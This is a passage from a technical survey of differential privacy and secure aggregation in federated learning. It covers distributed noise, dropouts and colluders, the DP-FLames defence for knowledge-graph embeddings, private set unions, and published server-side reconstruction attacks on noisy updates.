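To hide a client, the system clips its update to a maximum length $C$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

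$$\sigma = \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the standard deviation of the noise is 4.84 times $C$. Alice's singleton row (4, 5, 2, 9) has length 11.2, so with $C = 11.2$ the noise on each entry has a standard deviation of about 54, which is large enough to hide her values. If 1,000 clients had changed the row in the same way, the sum would be (4000, 5000, 2000, 9000) and the noise would hardly matter.

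A trusted server could add this noise to the sum. Without a trusted server, each client can add a share of the noise, because the variances of independent random numbers add up. With 100 clients, each adds noise with one hundredth of the variance, or a standard deviation of 5.4. That is too little to protect a client whose individual update the server sees, but with secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum, where the noise has the full standard deviation of 54.

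If each client had to protect itself alone, each would add noise with a standard deviation of 54. The summed noise would then have 100 times the variance of one client's noise, so its standard deviation would be 540, ten times larger than necessary.

Capano and colleagues measured the difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 100 clients per round. Accuracy without noise was 92.3%.

| Who adds the noise | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ |
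|---|---|---|---|
| Full amount in the sum, once | 87.1% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
| Shares that allow for 50 colluders | 80.0% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Shares that allow for 99 colluders | 15.2% | 47.5% | 72.7% |
| Each client protects itself | 39.6% | 63.0% | 69.6% |

Apple combines secure aggregation and differential privacy to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph.

### Noise in whole numbers

Secure aggregation adds whole numbers modulo $R$, but ordinary Gaussian noise isn't limited to whole numbers. To use it, clients would have to round their noisy values before the addition. The server would then receive a sum of rounded values, which can't be computed from the exact noisy sum, so a privacy proof for the exact sum wouldn't cover it.

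Kairouz and colleagues use the discrete Gaussian distribution instead, which gives each whole number $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}$. The sum of two such numbers isn't exactly discrete Gaussian, but if each has a variance of about 3, the probabilities agree with a discrete Gaussian's to within about one part in $10^{12}$.

The match is worse when thousands of clients each add very little noise. For 10,000 clients whose shares have a standard deviation of 0.5, Capano and colleagues' bound on the leak is a million times larger than the bound for Skellam noise. A Skellam number is the difference between two random counts, and sums of Skellam numbers are also Skellam numbers.

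The updates need rounding too. Kairouz and colleagues round randomly. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise, so the result is right on average. With 16 bits per entry, their system nearly matched the accuracy of a trusted server that adds ordinary Gaussian noise. Before rounding, each client also mixes all the entries of its update with a public rotation, so that no single entry is large enough to overflow. This is a problem for embedding tables, because an update with 100 non-zero rows becomes one with hardly any zeros.

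### Missing shares

A client that drops out takes its share of the noise with it. If 36 of 100 clients drop out, the noise in the sum has 64% of the planned variance and 80% of the planned standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ rises by roughly a quarter. Colluders have the same effect, because they know their own shares and can subtract them. To allow for $t$ colluders and $s$ dropouts among $n$ clients, each client needs a variance of at least

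$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n - t - s}.$$

To tolerate 33 colluders and 20 dropouts among 100 clients, each client must add 1/47 of the required noise variance instead of 1/100. If all 100 clients are honest and stay, the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is 46% larger than needed.

*Dordis* (2022) has clients add extra noise to allow for dropouts, and the server removes the surplus once it knows which clients remain. Suppose four hospitals need a total variance of 12 and want to allow for one dropout. Each adds two pieces of noise, with variances of 3 and 1. If one hospital leaves, the other three have contributed 3 × 4 = 12, so no noise is removed. If all four stay, the total is 16, so each hospital reveals its smaller piece and the server subtracts it, which leaves 12. The clients need a reliable list of who dropped out, because a server that hid a dropout could remove the smaller pieces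 when they were still needed.

Colluding clients are harder to defend against. In some systems, clients pick their noise from an encrypted list without learning which number they picked, so they cannot subtract it. Because of this method's overhead, Capano and colleagues found it only in systems that add noise once, to a finished model.

Any curious client knows its own share of the noise, so it has the same advantage as a single colluder. This makes splitting the noise much less useful in small federations. With two hospitals, each has to add the full amount. With three, each adds half the variance, and the standard deviation of the noise in the sum is only about 30% smaller than if each had added the full amount.

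Fake clients are the worst case. If the server runs 99 of 100 clients and those 99 add no noise, the noise protecting the real client has a tenth of the planned standard deviation, and the client's $\varepsilon$ is more than ten times as large as planned. Distributed noise therefore doesn't remove the need to check that clients are real.

The published $\varepsilon$ can also understate the privacy loss to the server. Many calculations lower $\varepsilon$ to account for random sampling, since an attacker who doesn't know whether a client took part in a round learns less about that client. Kairouz and colleagues use this reduction and acknowledge that it doesn't apply to the party that contacts the clients, which is normally the server.

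### DP-FLames

Hu and colleagues, who attacked FedE both as the server and as a client, also designed a defence called DP-FLames. Each hospital adds noise itself during local training, without secure aggregation, so the defence protects against both the server and the other hospitals.

DP-FLames protects individual triples, treating two graphs as neighbours if they differ in one triple but have the same entities and relations. Hu and colleagues rule out protecting whole entities because the table has a row for each entity, which already reveals that it exists. DP-FLames can therefore hide a single diagnosis of patient 17, but not the patient's presence in the data.

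Standard private training clips each triple's gradient and adds noise to every row of the embedding table. In a knowledge graph, this noise is much larger than the signal, because a batch of 64 triples touches at most 128 of the 14,505 rows in FB15k-237. With Hu and colleagues' settings, the 64 clipped gradients add up to a vector of length 77 at most. The noise on the whole table has a length of about 1,640, but it would be only about 154 on 128 rows.

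DP-FLames therefore adds noise only to the active rows. It has to choose them privately, since the choice can leak information. Hu and colleagues point out that an earlier system skipped this step, and that the positions of its updated rows revealed exactly which entities were in the training data.

The algorithm chooses rows privately by ranking them by how much they changed and finding the largest drop. Suppose the changes have lengths 5, 4.6, 4.1, 0 and 0, and one triple can alter a row by at most 0.8. No single triple could close the gap between 4.1 and 0, so the algorithm would choose the same three rows with or without it. The algorithm adds noise to the size of the gap and releases the list of rows only if the noisy gap is large enough. Otherwise it skips the noisy update for that step.

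| Dataset and scoring rule | No noise | Noise on every row | DP-FLames | DP-FLames, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.319 |
| FB15k-237, RotatE | 0.368 | 0.051 | 0.090 | 0.295 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.314 | 0.007 | 0.234 | 0.276 |
| NELL-995, TransE | 0.687 | 0.152 | 0.142 | 0.469 |
| NELL-995, RotatE | 0.730 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.382 |

These are mean reciprocal ranks at $\varepsilon = 16$. The adaptive version starts with more noise and reduces it by 5% whenever accuracy on a set of test questions stops improving. With TransE and RotatE, most of the gain comes from this schedule rather than from choosing rows. On NELL-995, choosing rows alone did slightly worse than adding noise to every row, and even the adaptive version lost between a third and a half of the score.

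The schedule needs public test questions, because checking accuracy on private triples would leak information about them. DP-FLames also takes the head-relation pairs for its false training examples from a public dataset. Hospitals could find public data about drugs and diseases, but not about their patients.

Adding noise to the tables lowered the attacks' average F1 score from 83.1% to 59.4%, below the 67% an attacker gets by answering "yes" every time.

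The printed algorithm raises a doubt about these results. It always looks for a gap after at least 64 rows, but 64 triples touch rows only 128 times, so the 64th row can have changed by at most 1.6. With the stated settings, the gap would normally have to exceed about 4.6 to pass the test, so almost every step would fail and the model would learn almost nothing from the real triples. The experiments probably used code that differed from the printed version, in which case the $\varepsilon$ of 16 may not apply to it.

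### How much an epsilon of 16 promises

Even if the figure is right, an $\varepsilon$ of 16 is a weak guarantee. It allows probabilities to differ by a factor of $e^{16}$, or 8.9 million. An attacker who initially gives a fact a one-in-a-million chance of being in the data could end up 90% sure of it. For a patient with ten triples, $\varepsilon$ is 160, which rules out practically nothing.

Researchers do use values like this. Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026), in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, list the settings of several dozen studies of federated learning with noise. Most of the studies use values of 10 or below, but several go up to 20 and one goes up to 1,000.

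The measured drop in attack success is still useful evidence, because the bound covers the best possible attack by someone who may know everything except the one triple. The attackers in the experiment had much less information. But the experiment shows only that three attacks fail, whereas a small $\varepsilon$ would also limit attacks not yet invented.

### A union that leaves out rare items

A differentially private union, unlike an exact one, leaves out items that too few clients hold. Each client contributes a limited number of items, the clients add noise to the count for each item, and the server keeps the items whose noisy count passes a threshold.

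If each client enters one item, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise on each count needs a standard deviation of 4.84. The threshold must be about 22 to keep the probability that an item with a single holder passes to at most $10^{-5}$. If each client enters 100 items, it affects 100 counts, so the noise has to be ten times larger and the threshold rises to about 250.

A round of 100 Taobao users could therefore hardly ever get an item into the union. In a round of 10,000 users with 100 goods each, spread over the 143,534 goods in Niu and colleagues' test, the average good would have seven holders, so only goods about 36 times as popular as the average would enter the union. Training would never update the other rows, even though they are the reason a shop with a huge catalogue wants a large table.

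The threshold doesn't grow with the number of clients, so computing one union over many more of them helps. With ten million users, the average good would have about 7,000 holders in the test catalogue, but only 0.5 in the full catalogue of two billion goods.

Three hospitals can't reach a threshold of 22. They could count patients instead of hospitals. Asthma would then pass if 400 patients have it, while a patient's name, with a count of 1, would almost certainly stay out. The guarantee would cover each patient but not the hospital as a whole.

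Adding noise to the count also closes a gap in exact thresholds such as the one in Suimon and colleagues' protocol. When 11 colluders claim a row under a threshold of 12, its release lets them infer with certainty that someone else holds it. A noisy count would prevent them from being sure.

### Attacks on noisy updates

Noise protects clients even from a server that tampers with the model, because each client clips its update and adds noise after training, whatever model it received. In the suppression attack of Pasquini and colleagues, the other clients' updates become zero, but their shares of the noise remain in the sum. The server therefore gets the target's clipped update plus the full amount of noise.

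How much the noise hides depends on $\varepsilon$. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on clients that clip and add noise but send their updates without secure aggregation. The malicious server recovered the main subject of private photos at $\varepsilon = 10$.

Earlier attacks that plant an extra layer fail against clipped updates, because the layer greatly increases the gradient's norm and clipping then shrinks everything in the gradient. You et al. reduce the norm of the planted gradient by having the altered model cut out the main subject of each photo and ignore the background. Some of the planted parameters always have a gradient of zero, so the server receives only noise for them. It uses these values to estimate the noise and filter it out of the reconstructed photo.

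More noise might stop this attack, but it would also make the model less accurate. You et al. cite an earlier system whose accuracy was up to 24% lower at $\varepsilon = 10$ and 52% lower at $\varepsilon = 1$. If a server suppressed the other clients under distributed noise, it would receive much the same thing as in their experiment, which was one clipped update with the full noise, so secure aggregation may not add much protection in that case. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) covers attacks on systems that use both secure aggregation and differential privacy.

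Some researchers would have every client add enough noise to protect itself fully. Diana and colleagues know of no other robust defence against their attack on the sum, and accept that this noise makes the model less useful. In Wei and colleagues' system, each client adds its own noise and then splits the noisy update into shares for several servers. The update stays noisy even if all the servers collude, which is an advantage over having each client add a smaller amount of noise. Wei and colleagues also report much better accuracy than with local noise alone. Splitting an update into shares doesn't change the sum, so any gain would have to come from clients adding less noise.

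### The case for leaving noise out

Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues (2026) rely on secure aggregation without added noise in *FPLIER*, a system that looks for patterns in the activity of thousands of genes in patients from several hospitals. They argue that enough noise for a strong privacy guarantee could ruin such a model, because biomedical data have many measurements and few patients. They leave differential privacy for later work.

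Instead, they test how well an attacker can tell whether a given patient was in the training data. The result depends on the rank of the data, the number of independent directions that the patients' records span. If there are fewer patients than genes, the records span only part of the space, and an attacker can check whether a candidate lies in that part, much like the span check on text. Once the records span the whole space, every candidate passes this check and the attacker does little better than guessing.

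Public data can fill the embedding space. In one test, the system added 10,316 public samples to the 1,032 private samples held by three hospitals. Each hospital can also run the reconstruction attack on its own patients' data before the release and object if too many patients are recognisable.

This is a reasonable approach for a few institutions that trust the server to follow the protocol, though it covers only the attacks they try. It would carry over to some rows of an embedding table better than to others. If every hospital also trained on a public medical graph, many more triples would contribute to the row for asthma. No public graph contains patient 17, so that patient's row would still come from one hospital's records alone.
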